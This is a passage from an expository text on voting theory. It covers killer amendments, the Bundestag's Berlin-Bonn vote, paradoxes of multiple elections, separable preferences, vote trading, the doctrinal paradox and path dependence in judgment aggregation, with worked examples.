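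The vote on the amendment is hard to interpret because people on both sides may have voted strategically. Republicans backed the amendment by 148 to 46 but opposed the amended bill by 119 to 75, so at least 73 of them supported the amendment and then didn't vote for the bill. They may have sincerely opposed both segregation and federal aid, as Riker's table lists them, or they may have supported the amendment only to sink the bill. If just 17 of the amendment's 225 supporters preferred the original bill, and everyone else voted sincerely, a majority preferred the original to the amended version. In that case, if the whip counts were right, there would be no cycle and the original bill would be the Condorcet winner.

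The Democrats' votes point the other way. 77 Democrats voted for the amendment, but 119 voted for the amended bill, so at least 42 voted for a version they hadn't supported in the previous vote. Some may have preferred the amended bill all along and opposed the amendment to save the original. We can't tell from the vote totals alone how many people on either side were hiding their preferences.

Gerry Mackie disputes the preferences that Riker inferred and asks why the bill's supporters didn't protect it. If northern Democrats who wanted school aid had voted against the amendment, the original bill would have survived and, on Riker's account, passed. Riker later answered that their constituents would not have accepted such a vote. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) replies that what happened in 1957 "destroys" Riker's explanation, because the same issues came up and the same legislators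 did vote strategically against a desegregation amendment.

The 1957 vote shows that these legislators could vote strategically, but it doesn't prove that they felt equally free to do so in 1956. They may have learned from losing the first bill, or found the tactic easier to defend once voters had seen what happened. Still, anyone who attributes the 1956 votes to pressure from constituents has to explain why that pressure weakened within a year, which the roll calls don't show.

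### Looking for other killer amendments

*Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (Jenkins and Munger, 2003) asks a general version of Mackie's question, which is why some killer amendments succeed when strategic voting should always defeat them. Jenkins and Munger point to political limits on how legislators can vote. A legislator who supports both the bill and the amendment may find it hard to explain at home why they voted against something their voters care about. Researchers had by then proposed five cases of successful killer amendments, including the Powell amendment, and all five concerned race, an issue that voters could easily follow.

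One of these cases has the direct evidence that the Powell case lacks. In the years after the American Civil War, a race-based amendment killed a bill to fund the College of William and Mary in Virginia. Two months later, members voted on the original bill. Such a vote is about as close as a legislature comes to testing what would have happened without the amendment, although members' opinions could have changed in the meantime.

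Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched more systematically, using every roll-call vote in the House from 1953 to 2004. They first looked for bills that the House amended and then defeated. For these bills, they used NOMINATE, a statistical method that places legislators and votes in a space of one or more dimensions, to see whether the amendment had introduced a second issue and changed the coalitions. Finally, they examined the historical evidence for the remaining cases. They found five likely killer amendments, four of which were new to researchers.

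The second dimension matters because single-peaked preferences along one line rule out a cycle. However, an amendment can defeat a bill without a cycle. Legislators at one extreme may support an amendment because they like it, while those at the other extreme support it because it will make the bill unacceptable to the middle. The amendment then passes and the amended bill loses. Finocchiaro and Jenkins left out this possibility because earlier work had found little systematic evidence that it happened often. Their method also assumes that legislators vote sincerely. The researchers did expect some strategic voting on killer amendments, and they looked for signs of it in how badly the model fitted those votes.

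Five cases in half a century suggest that killer amendments rarely defeat a bill in its final vote. The search would miss bills that sponsors withdrew before that vote, or never introduced because they expected a damaging amendment. It would also miss killer amendments that leaders kept off the floor.

### Berlin or Bonn

On 20 June 1991, the German parliament, the Bundestag, voted on where the newly united country should seat its parliament and government. Members first voted 489 to 147 against a compromise that would have moved the parliament to Berlin and left the government in Bonn. They then rejected a motion to keep parliament and government in the same place. In the final vote, Berlin beat Bonn by 338 to 320, so Bonn would have won if ten of Berlin's supporters had switched sides.

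The final vote is good evidence that a majority preferred Berlin to Bonn. With the same voters voting sincerely in a different order, Bonn could have won only if the compromise had first beaten Berlin and then lost to Bonn. Whether the order decided the vote therefore depends on two comparisons that the Bundestag never made.

The heavy defeat of the compromise doesn't settle either comparison, because members who ranked it second could have voted against it in the hope of getting Berlin or Bonn. If all 320 members who voted for Bonn preferred the compromise to Berlin, since it would have kept the government in Bonn, only ten of the members who voted for Berlin would have had to agree for the compromise to beat Berlin by 330 to 328. And if everyone who voted for Berlin preferred the compromise to Bonn, it would have beaten Bonn by 338 to 320. The compromise could therefore have been the Condorcet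 winner even though it lost by 342 votes.

The compromise could equally have been near the bottom of the majority ranking. Many members objected to separating parliament from government, and some of Bonn's supporters may have preferred a complete move over a divided capital. A critic would need members' rankings that include the compromise, preferably from before the debate, to show that the voting order decided the outcome.

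## Dividing a decision into separate issues

The Bundestag could have settled the Berlin question with two votes, one on where to seat the parliament and one on where to seat the government, instead of voting on whole plans. A combination of answers, one for each issue, is a *bundle*. "Parliament in Berlin, government in Bonn" is one of four possible bundles, and two separate votes could have produced it even if most members hated the idea of a split.

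Groups often divide a decision into separate issues because it saves work. With ten yes-or-no issues, a group can hold ten votes instead of asking people to rank 1,024 bundles. But separate votes record only what people want on each issue, so they miss which answers people want together.

### A winning bundle that nobody chose

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, found that the winning bundle can be the least popular one. Their basic example, relabelled with yes and no, has 13 voters and three issues. YNN means yes on the first issue and no on the other two.

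| Bundle | Voters who choose it |
|---|---|
| YNN, NYN, NNY | 3 each |
| YYN, YNY, NYY | 1 each |
| YYY | 1 |
| NNN | 0 |

Six voters vote yes on the first issue: the three who chose YNN and those who chose YYN, YNY and YYY. The other seven vote no. The other two issues also fail by 7 to 6, so NNN wins although nobody chose it.

The 13 voters give 39 answers in total, and NNN matches 21 of them, more than any other bundle. Brams and colleagues prove that separate majority votes always select the bundle with the most matches. Choosing this way is sensible if a voter who gets two of the three answers they wanted is roughly two-thirds satisfied, but not if one wrong answer spoils the other two.

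We can't tell from the ballots whether NNN is a bad result, because different preferences can produce the same votes. Suppose the issues are three proposed clinics. If everyone would rather have any number of clinics than none, all 13 voters rank NNN last. But if the nine voters who want a single clinic value it at +1 and each of the others at −2, and the remaining four judge each clinic on its own, then NNN is the Condorcet winner.

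With four issues, the winning bundle can be the exact opposite of the most popular one. If two voters choose each of YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY, and three choose NNNN, every issue passes by 6 to 5, so YYYY wins. With two issues, the winning bundle never ranks below third of the four in popularity.

The paradox can also occur with only three voters, who choose YYN, NYY and YNY. Every issue passes by 2 to 1, so YYY wins, although it ties for last place with the other bundles that nobody chose. This is the majority cycle from the first section in another form. If the issues are whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A, then voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB answer YYN, NYY and YNY, and the group answers yes to all three. Brams and colleagues prove that every majority cycle produces their paradox in this way. No ranking fits YYY, so here the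 winning bundle is impossible as well as unpopular. The next section deals with constraints of this kind.

In a real case from 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Eleven received more yes than no votes in Los Angeles County, and none of the roughly 1.8 million ballots studied there was on the winning side of all 28. This is less surprising given that there are about 268 million ways to answer yes or no 28 times, so more than 99 per cent of them had to go unchosen. The most common choices were to abstain on every proposition (1.75 per cent) and to vote no on every one (1.72 per cent).

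Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot provide a better test, because they had only eight possible bundles of yes (Y) and no (N) answers. YNY won, although fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen it and it came fifth. YYY had 26 per cent and NNN had 25 per cent. Many of those voters may have found YNY an acceptable compromise, but the ballots did not record whether they did.

It can also be harmless when few people vote for every part of the winning bundle. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Democrats passed the budget without any Republican votes, while most Republicans backed the trade agreement. But a member could support either measure without caring what happened to the other, so there was no particular reason for the same people to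 want both.

### Separable preferences

Whether a group can safely split a decision depends largely on whether voters see the issues as connected. A voter's preferences are *separable* if the answer they want on each issue stays the same whatever the group decides on the others. For example, someone who wants a new library whether or not the town repaves its main street has separable preferences on those two issues. Preferences are not separable when a voter wants a bus lane only if the town also buys more buses.

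Cost can connect issues that have nothing else in common. A voter may like each of five projects and still not want to pay for all five. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which concern about cost makes preferences non-separable.

If you have a voter's full ranking of the bundles, you can test for separability by comparing every pair of bundles that differ on just one issue. For each issue, the voter must prefer the same answer in every pair. That takes 4 comparisons for two yes-or-no issues, 12 for three and 5,120 for ten. A quicker check is to compare the top of the ranking with the bottom. If the preferences are separable, the last bundle must be the opposite of the first on every issue, because it contains the answer the voter likes less on each one. For two issues, passing this check proves separability.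 For three or more, the check can only rule separability out, because some non-separable rankings also pass.

Ordinary yes-or-no ballots can't show whether a member's answer on one issue depends on the result of another. Without rankings, an organiser can ask members about this before the vote. If several say their answer would change, those issues probably belong in the same vote.

Separability is a strong condition. With two yes-or-no issues, 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the bundles are separable. With three issues, only 384 of 40,320 are, less than 1 per cent. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, call it "very demanding" and unlikely to hold in practice. These counts don't measure how often separability fails, though, because people don't pick their rankings at random, and many councils vote on matters that have little to do with each other.

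### A pool, a tennis court and five voters

Xia, Lang and Ying describe a town that has to decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Its five voters rank the four bundles as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
| Voters 3 and 4 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
| Voter 5 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

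Voters 1 to 4 want one facility but not two. Reversing every decision in their favourite outcome doesn't produce their last choice, so their preferences, unlike voter 5's, aren't separable.

The majority relation contains no cycle. "Pool only" beats "court only" by 3 to 2, each of them beats "neither" by 5 to 0, and "neither" beats "both" by 4 to 1. "Both" loses to every other option, and "pool only" is the Condorcet winner.

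Suppose the town holds both votes on the same day, and everyone votes on each project according to their favourite bundle. Voters 1, 2 and 5 vote for the pool, and voters 3, 4 and 5 vote for the court. Each project passes by 3 to 2, so the town builds both, the outcome that four of the five voters rank last.

If the town votes on the pool first and announces the result before the second vote, the pool again passes by 3 to 2. Everyone then knows that a vote for the court is a vote to build both, and voters 1 to 4 reject it, so the town builds only the pool. If the town votes on the court first, the court passes and the pool fails for the same reason, so it builds only the court.

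The order of votes therefore decides the outcome, even though there is a Condorcet winner and no cycle. With an amendment agenda over the four bundles, sincere voters would have chosen "pool only" whatever the order. Here, as at the flying club, the first vote eliminates two alternatives, and the Condorcet winner can be one of them.

Voting for the answer in one's favourite bundle is optimistic, since it assumes the other issues will turn out well. Xia, Lang and Ying note that experiments give this assumption some support, but still call it arbitrary. If people were cautious instead, voters 1 to 4 would vote against any proposal that came up while "both" was still possible.

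| How people vote | Both votes at once | Pool first | Court first |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer in their favourite bundle | Both | Pool only | Court only |
| Against the answer that could lead to their worst bundle | Neither | Court only | Pool only |
| Strategically | No clear prediction | Pool only | Pool only |

Caution reverses the effect of the order. Cautious voters reject the first facility for fear of getting both, then unanimously approve the second. If they decide on both at once, the town gets neither, although all five would prefer either facility to none. So an organiser who knows the voters' rankings but not how they deal with uncertainty can't tell whether it is better for a facility to come first or second.

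Strategic voters get "pool only" in either order. If the vote on the court comes first, they foresee that accepting it leads to "court only" and rejecting it leads to "pool only". Voters 1, 2 and 5 prefer "pool only", so they reject the court. Voter 5 wants the court whatever happens to the pool, but votes against it because the pool would fail if the court passed.

### Voting on the issues in sequence

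*A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that when preferences aren't separable, majority votes on each issue can fail to select a Condorcet winner. Such votes can also select a *Condorcet loser*, which is a bundle that loses to every other, or even a bundle that every voter ranks last. Voting on the issues in sequence rules out these last two results, because the final vote is between two bundles and the winner therefore beats at least one other.

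Xia, Lang and Ying give an example with just three voters and three projects, A, B and C.

| | Ranking of bundles, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A and B; none; four others; A and C; all three |
| Voter 2 | A and C; none; four others; all three; A and B |
| Voter 3 | B and C; none; B; C; all three; A and B; A; A and C |

The group votes on A, then B, then C, and at each step people vote for the answer in their favourite bundle among those still possible. Voters 1 and 2 pass A, voters 1 and 3 pass B, and voters 2 and 3 pass C, so the group ends up with all three projects. Yet every voter would prefer any of the four bundles without A to this outcome, which beats only one bundle, "A and B". Building nothing is the Condorcet winner, and strategic voters would have chosen it.

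A more careful choice of order can help. In *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, Lang and Xia (2009) note that separate votes can lead to paradoxes, while asking for full preferences over all the bundles soon becomes impractical. Their sequential approach requires an order in which no voter's preference on any issue depends on later issues. For example, diners choosing a shared meal may want red wine with beef and white with fish, but have a fixed opinion about the main course. Their preferences aren't separable, but if they choose the main course first, they will know what it is when they vote on the wine.

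When such an order exists and everyone votes sincerely, the majority winners at each step together form the Condorcet winner, if there is one. This is because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to any bundle that differs from it on only one issue. Since preferences on that issue don't depend on the answers to later ones, the same majority prefers the Condorcet winner's answer when the issue comes up, provided that the group has chosen the Condorcet winner's answers on all earlier issues.

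Neither voting order meets the condition for the pool and the court, because voters 1 to 4 need to know the outcome for each facility before deciding on the other. The group therefore has to decide both questions in one vote among four bundles. A group with many issues could hold a vote like this for each cluster of connected issues and vote separately on the rest.

### Strategic voters and linked issues

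Even when people vote on the issues in a suitable order, they may do better by not voting sincerely. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) has an example with three residents, who have these rankings.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Both | Court only | Pool only | Neither |
| Resident 2 | Pool only | Both | Court only | Neither |
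| Resident 3 | Court only | Neither | Pool only | Both |

All three residents have a fixed opinion about the pool, so they should vote on it first. With sincere voting, the pool passes by 2 to 1, residents 2 and 3 then reject the court, and the result is "pool only". But resident 1 can predict this. If the pool fails, the residents will build the court, and resident 1 prefers "court only" to "pool only". So resident 1 votes against the pool, despite wanting it whether or not the court is built, and the result is "court only".

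If the vote on the court comes first, strategic residents end up with "pool only". Strategic voting doesn't remove the effect of order here because there is no Condorcet winner. "Court only" beats "pool only", which beats "both", which beats "court only".

The setter's choice of order can matter far more with more issues. Two issues can be ordered in two ways and three issues in six, and in both cases Xia, Conitzer and Lang construct preferences for which each order leads strategic voters to a different bundle. With four or more issues, they construct preferences for which every bundle wins under some order.

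They also show that, with ten issues and at least 201 voters, strategic voting can for some preferences select a bundle that every voter ranks among the worst seven of the 1,024. There are 969 other bundles that all the voters prefer to it. This can happen because the winning bundle has to beat only ten others on its way through the tree, one for each issue. Each contest needs only a bare majority, which can be made up of different people each time.

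Drawing the order of the issues by lot doesn't always prevent a bad result. Xia, Conitzer and Lang also construct preferences for at least 2,048 voters for which every order of the ten issues leads to the same bundle, W, which every voter ranks among the worst twelve. W, which has a yes on every issue, beats the ten bundles that differ from it on one issue, and those ten beat all the rest. W would lose to any of the other 1,013 bundles, but whatever the order, it is compared only with those ten.

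The problem in this case comes from dividing the decision into issues, whatever order the group votes in. An auditor who tried every order would get the same result each time and might wrongly conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't indicate how often strategic voters do this badly. They also assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. They show only that when there is no Condorcet winner, voters' good information and careful reasoning don't guarantee even a tolerable result.

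### Separable preferences can still form a cycle

When preferences are separable and each issue is a yes-or-no choice, strategic voters vote sincerely, and the order of the issues no longer matters. But the majority relation over bundles may still contain a cycle. Suppose three voters each add up the values of the projects the group builds, and they value projects X and Y as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
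|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Y only | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Each project fails by 2 to 1 when the group votes on it separately. Voters 1 and 2 prefer both projects to neither, voters 2 and 3 prefer neither to X alone, and voters 1 and 3 prefer X alone to both, so the majority preferences among these three options form a cycle.

Kadane (1972), in *On division of the question*, showed that if preferences are separable and people vote sincerely, any Condorcet winner must be the bundle made up of the majority's answer on each issue. If there is no Condorcet winner, that bundle is still in the top cycle.

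The proof starts with any bundle other than the bundle of majority answers and changes its answers one at a time to the ones that majorities want. Because preferences are separable, a majority approves each change whatever the other answers are. So every other bundle loses to a bundle with one more majority answer, and can't be a Condorcet winner. The changes also form a chain of majority wins from any other bundle to the bundle of majority answers, which puts that bundle in the top cycle.

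An organiser therefore needs to check only one bundle, the one made up of the majority answers. If the issues are separable and that bundle loses to any other, there is no Condorcet winner.

The bundle of majority answers can be bad for everyone, even when preferences are separable. Kadane imagines three measures, each of which taxes a different one of three voters a dollar and gives the other two thirty cents each. Every measure passes by 2 to 1. Each voter pays a dollar and receives sixty cents in total, so all three would have preferred to reject all three measures.

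Replacing majority rule with another way of deciding each issue won't reliably prevent this. In *A dichotomy theorem on the existence of efficient or neutral sequential voting*, Xia and Lang (2009) cite a theorem by Benoît and Kornhauser about rules that fill each seat or settle each issue separately. When the set of bundles meets certain conditions, dictatorship is the only such rule that never produces a result worse for everyone than some other bundle.

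Separability limits how low the result can rank for all voters at once. With ten issues, at least half the voters support each majority answer, so at least one voter gets five or more of the answers they want. That voter ranks the result above the 31 bundles that differ from it only by reversing one or more of those five answers. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang also show that, with some separable preferences, every voter ranks the result among the worst 64 of the 1,024 bundles.

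### Trading votes

In the example with projects X and Y, voters 1 and 2 can both gain by making a deal. Voter 1 votes for Y, voter 2 votes for X, and both projects pass. Voters 1 and 2 each get 1 instead of 0, while voter 3 gets −4.

The deal depends on voters keeping their promises. If the group votes on X first and passes it, voter 1 already has what they wanted and would rather reject Y. Voter 2 can foresee this and won't agree to the deal unless something binds voter 1. Voter 3 can also try to break up the deal by joining voter 1 against Y, since both prefer X alone to both projects. A single vote on both projects as a package protects the deal from this kind of betrayal.

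The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that the problem of cycles disappears where such deals are normal. Between 1967 and 1975, several researchers independently reached almost the opposite conclusion. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977) resolves the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of deal.

He calls it *logrolling* when a majority agrees to impose a bundle that all its members prefer to the issue-by-issue result. If preferences are separable and the issues are yes-or-no, this can happen only when there is no Condorcet winner, because any Condorcet winner would be the issue-by-issue result. When there is no Condorcet winner, some majority can always make such a deal.

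*Vote trading* can defeat a Condorcet winner, and it requires only enough traders to change the outcome while everyone else votes as before. Suppose five voters value two projects as follows.

| | X | Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Voter 4 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Voter 5 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Both projects fail by 3 to 2, and building neither is the Condorcet winner. If voters 1 and 2 trade votes, both projects pass by 3 to 2, although voters 3, 4 and 5 all prefer building neither to building both. Voters 3 and 4 could undo the trade by each voting against the project they like, but they would have to find out about the trade in time and trust each other to vote that way.

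So a trade isn't evidence of a cycle, and an auditor needs to know whether those who gained were a majority. Miller also notes that when preferences aren't separable, a majority may gain from a deal even without a cycle. In the five-voter town, simultaneous votes approve both facilities, but voters 1 to 4 would all gain by agreeing on the pool alone.

Lacy and Niou find that vote trading, like sequential voting, prevents groups from choosing Condorcet losers and bundles that everyone ranks last. They argue that legislatures are better suited to both methods than referendums are. In the town example, voter 3 could keep the town from building both projects by giving up the court, and voter 1 could do it by giving up the pool. If both give way without telling each other, the town gets neither. Five people in a room can agree on who gives way, but this is much harder for thousands of people filling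 in ballots at home.

Trades can help or harm the group as a whole. James Buchanan and Tullock defended them partly because they let people who care strongly about one issue give up votes on issues they care less about. In the three-voter example, the trade lowers the total value from 0 to −2. If each loss were −1 instead of −2, the trade would raise the total from 0 to 2. Each voter's ranking of the bundles would stay the same, and so would the cycle. Rankings alone therefore can't show whether a trade does more good than harm.

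### Whether to submit a package or its parts

Many assemblies let members demand separate votes on the parts of a motion. Kadane quotes *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American manual of meeting procedure, which requires the group to divide a motion of independent resolutions if even one member asks.

He proves that if the chair automatically divides every amendment in this way and preferences are separable, the group can reach the bundle of majority answers from any starting point, and every further amendment then fails. Majority preferences still form a cycle, but members can no longer propose the changes between bundles that would complete it. In the example of the three taxes, a motion to reject all of them would pass unanimously as one amendment, and under the usual rule nobody would ask to divide it. If the chair divided it automatically, each of its three parts would fail by 2 to 1,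 leaving everyone worse off.

Kadane thought the same reasoning might explain what happened to revisions of American state constitutions in the late 1960s.

| How voters received the revision | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As a single package | California, Maryland, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island | All five defeated |
| In separate parts | Florida, Hawaii, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania | 35 of 37 parts passed |

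Kadane's explanation is that most voters favoured reform in general, but small groups strongly opposed particular articles. Those groups would all vote against a package, but in separate votes each would oppose only the articles it disliked. The pattern covers only nine states, and the two methods were not assigned at random, so the packages may have contained more ambitious reforms, for instance. Kadane also has no data on what individual voters wanted.

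Suppose a convention drafts ten articles, and a different 6 per cent of voters hates each one enough to prefer the old constitution to any new one that includes it. Each of these voters likes the other nine articles, and the remaining 40 per cent of voters like all ten. Every article would pass by 94 per cent to 6 in a separate vote, but the ten would lose by 60 per cent to 40 as a package. Preferences here can be separable, and by Kadane's theorem the package's defeat means that there is no Condorcet winner. A convention that knows this can get its constitution passed by submitting the articles separately, even though 60 per cent of voters prefer the old one.

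## Keeping accepted propositions compatible with one another

A constitutional convention can usually adopt any combination of its articles, but other groups cannot adopt some combinations. There may be too little money for everything, a law may forbid adopting two measures together, or two claims may contradict each other. In these cases, the first few decisions can determine the rest.

Suppose a board of three can pay for any two of the projects A, B and C. Member 1 wants A and B, member 2 wants B and C, and member 3 wants A and C. Each member's plan is affordable and each project has a 2 to 1 majority, but the board can't pay for all three.

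If the board votes on one project at a time and commits the money as it goes, it funds the first two and has nothing left for the last. It funds A and B if the order is A, B, C, B and C if the order is B, C, A, and A and C if the order is C, A, B. A late vote therefore hurts a project here, although it helps under an amendment agenda with sincere voters. The dropped project had as much support as the other two, but the minutes won't show this if the board never votes on it.

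In the previous section, voting order mattered because voters' preferences linked the issues. Here it can matter even if nobody's opinion of one project depends on the others, because all the projects draw on the same budget.

### The doctrinal paradox

Logic can restrict a group's choices in the same way as a limited budget. In 1986, the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem for courts with several judges. Suppose three judges are hearing a claim for breach of contract. Let p be the proposition that a contract obliged the defendant not to do something, and q the proposition that the defendant did it. The defendant is legally liable if and only if "p and q" is true.

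| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant is liable if the court votes on p and q and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the verdict. Kornhauser later named this the *doctrinal paradox*. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that Vacca gave a similar example as early as 1921.

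If the court takes the three questions in turn and stays consistent with its earlier answers, it can reach three different results.

| Order of questions | Answers by vote | Answer that follows | What the court concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, "p and q" | Yes, yes | Yes | The defendant was bound, did it, and is liable |
| p, "p and q", q | Yes, no | No | The defendant was bound but didn't do it |
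| q, "p and q", p | Yes, no | No | The defendant did it but wasn't bound |

All three sets of conclusions are consistent, and each goes against the majority only on the last question. The second and third voting orders both clear the defendant, but for different reasons, which could matter to other people. A ruling that the contract didn't bind the defendant might affect everyone who signed the same contract.

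Other voting methods can't avoid the problem either. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no method of combining answers to p, q and "p and q" can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any answers the members might give, as long as each member's answers are complete and consistent.
- It treats all members alike.
- It decides each proposition only from the members' answers to that proposition, and uses the same rule for every proposition.
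- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

The example of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". A method that treats all judges alike and all propositions alike must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. The court contradicts itself if it accepts them all, and also if it rejects them all, because rejecting "not both" means accepting both p and q.

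For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter each to p, q and "not both", so the argument still works. With an even number, the judges can split equally between "p and q" and "not both", and no method that treats these alike can accept exactly one of them.

List and Pettit consider the third condition more open to dispute than the first two. A court that votes only on p and q and then infers the verdict drops this condition. That works if everyone agrees which questions are the premises, but people often don't. Someone sure that the defendant shouldn't be liable may treat that as a reason to doubt p or q.

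### When earlier decisions bind later ones

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) analyses groups that settle connected propositions one at a time. In the model, when a proposition comes up, the group first checks whether the propositions it has already accepted imply an answer. If they do, the group adopts that answer whatever its members think; otherwise, it follows their votes.

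This keeps the group consistent whatever order it votes in. List thinks the rule is most plausible when courts must follow precedent, when a party would lose credibility by breaking a promise, when decisions are hard to reverse, or when some propositions are logically prior to others. A group could instead keep its latest decision and revise an earlier one. The board would then fund the last project and cancel one of the first two.

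List adapts an example from Philip Pettit about a government with three members. All three agree that the government can increase spending in two areas without raising taxes, but not in three.

| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

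The government faces the same problem as the board, except that it also decides the limit on the money. If it decides on taxes first, it rules out an increase, approves more spending on education and health, and then has to refuse more for defence. If it decides on taxes last, it approves all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, although all three members oppose a tax increase.

List calls a decision *strongly path-dependent* if one order leads the group to accept a proposition and another leads it to accept the opposite. He proves that this happens if and only if the answers the group would give to each proposition on its own can't all be true together. When these answers conflict, some of them imply a proposition and others imply its opposite, so the result depends on which ones the group considers first. When they don't conflict, everything the group accepts is either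 one of these answers or follows from them, so it can never accept anything that contradicts them.

A decision is *weakly path-dependent* if different orders lead to different sets of accepted propositions, including when one order leads the group to accept a proposition and another leaves the question open. Suppose a board of five needs four votes to accept a proposition or its opposite. Members 1 to 4 accept p, and members 2 to 5 accept q, so only three accept both. If "p and q" comes up first, neither it nor its opposite has four votes, and the board leaves it open. If the board accepts p and q first, it has to accept "p and q" as well. List proves that when a group's answers from separate votes are consistent, weak path dependence occurs if and only if those answers imply a proposition that the group would not accept in a separate vote.

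A single person can have the same problem. Someone may feel that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and also that national service is justified if it reduces crime. Whether they support national service may depend on which thought they start from. They can solve this by making their views consistent, but a group can have the problem even when every member's views are consistent.

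List uses the impossibility theorem to show that no voting rule can guarantee that a group will avoid path dependence if the rule also allows members to hold any complete and consistent views, gives every member equal weight, and produces a definite answer on every proposition. As in the theorem, the rule must also treat every proposition alike and consider each one separately. Under any such rule, the order of voting matters for some combinations of members' views, though not necessarily all.

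### How people can exploit path dependence

In the government example, an agenda setter who wants more defence spending would put the vote on taxes last, and one who opposes it would put taxes first and defence last.

The members can also exploit path dependence by hiding their views, even if nobody can change the order. Suppose the government votes on taxes, education, health and defence, in that order. Member 3 wants more money for both health and defence, but cares most about defence. If she votes honestly, the money goes to education and health. If she votes against the health increase, it fails 2 to 1, and the government can then approve more money for defence without raising taxes.

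A fixed order, such as one that puts premises before conclusions, therefore stops only the first kind of manipulation. But List proves that if every order gives the same result, no single member can gain by misrepresenting their views under majority rule. The proof assumes that members never object to the group agreeing with them on more propositions. The reverse isn't true, because the order can matter even when no single member can change the result. If each judge in the court example were replaced by 100 judges with the same views, the order would still matter, but every majority would be 200 to 100, and only a large coalition could change one.

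### Three escape routes and their costs

List considers what happens when a group gives up each of his three conditions.

A group that can leave some questions open can require unanimity. The order of voting then makes no difference, but each member has a veto and the group may decide very little. With m questions, requiring a supermajority of more than (m−1)/m of the members prevents strong path dependence, though not weak path dependence. Fewer than 1/m of the members then oppose each accepted answer, so at least one member agrees with all of them. Since that member's views are consistent, the accepted answers are too. The group needs more than two thirds of its members to accept an answer when there are three questions, and more than 90 per cent when there are ten, which lets a tenth of the members block any decision.

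The group could instead stop giving members equal weight and adopt one person's views. This eliminates path dependence, but nobody else has a say. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which an authority decides only when the group's answers conflict, and members can appeal.

The remaining option is to rely on members having similar enough views. The order doesn't matter if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. List calls this *unidimensional alignment*. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. For example, ministers might line up from low to high spenders, with a different cut-off for each spending proposal. The three judges can't line up this way, because each is alone on one question and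 would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

A group can't count on its members having such views, and forbidding other views would be coercive. Black's single-peaked preferences have the same problem, although they require ordering alternatives, rather than people, along a line.

### A test for dangerous constraints

Before knowing what anyone thinks, an organiser can check whether the constraints might cause trouble. The test uses *minimal incompatible sets*, which are sets of yes-or-no answers that can't all hold together, but the rest can if the group drops any one.

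Majority answers are always compatible if and only if every minimal incompatible set has at most two members. This assumes that there are no ties and that each voter's own answers are compatible. List credits the result to Nehring and Puppe and to Dietrich and List, who published it in 2007.

Majority answers are always compatible with one another when no minimal incompatible set has more than two members. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who gave both answers, so any two majority answers must be compatible. If the majority's answers were incompatible as a whole, they would have to contain a minimal incompatible set of at most two answers, which this overlap rules out.

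If a minimal incompatible set has three or more answers, three voters are enough to cause a conflict. A conflict arises if each voter rejects a different one of three answers in the set and accepts everything else in it. Each of those three answers then has a 2 to 1 majority, and any others have unanimous support, so the group accepts the whole set.

| Decision | Largest minimal incompatible set | Members |
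|---|---|---|
| Fund at most two of three projects | Yes to A, yes to B, yes to C | 3 |
| Decide the contract case | Yes to p, yes to q, no to "p and q" | 3 |
| Set spending and taxes | Yes to three spending increases, no to higher taxes | 4 |
| Fund at most one of three projects | Yes to any two of them | 2 |

Majority voting is guaranteed to give compatible results only in the last decision. Even there, the guarantee fails if the board must also fund at least one project, because the three rejections then form a minimal incompatible set. If each of three voters wants a different project, every project loses 2 to 1 and none is funded.

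When costs are unequal, an organiser must check which combinations exceed the budget. If projects cost 7, 5 and 4 million and the board has 10 million, the most expensive project is incompatible with each of the others, but the two cheaper ones fit together. No minimal incompatible set has more than two members, so the budget is safe. Legal requirements are often safe too. One example is a rule that anyone who approves a new building must also approve a fire exit.

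In practice, people may give incompatible answers. If they vote on each project as though the budget were unlimited, the board can approve two projects when it can afford only one. The organiser therefore needs to ask for answers that fit the constraints.

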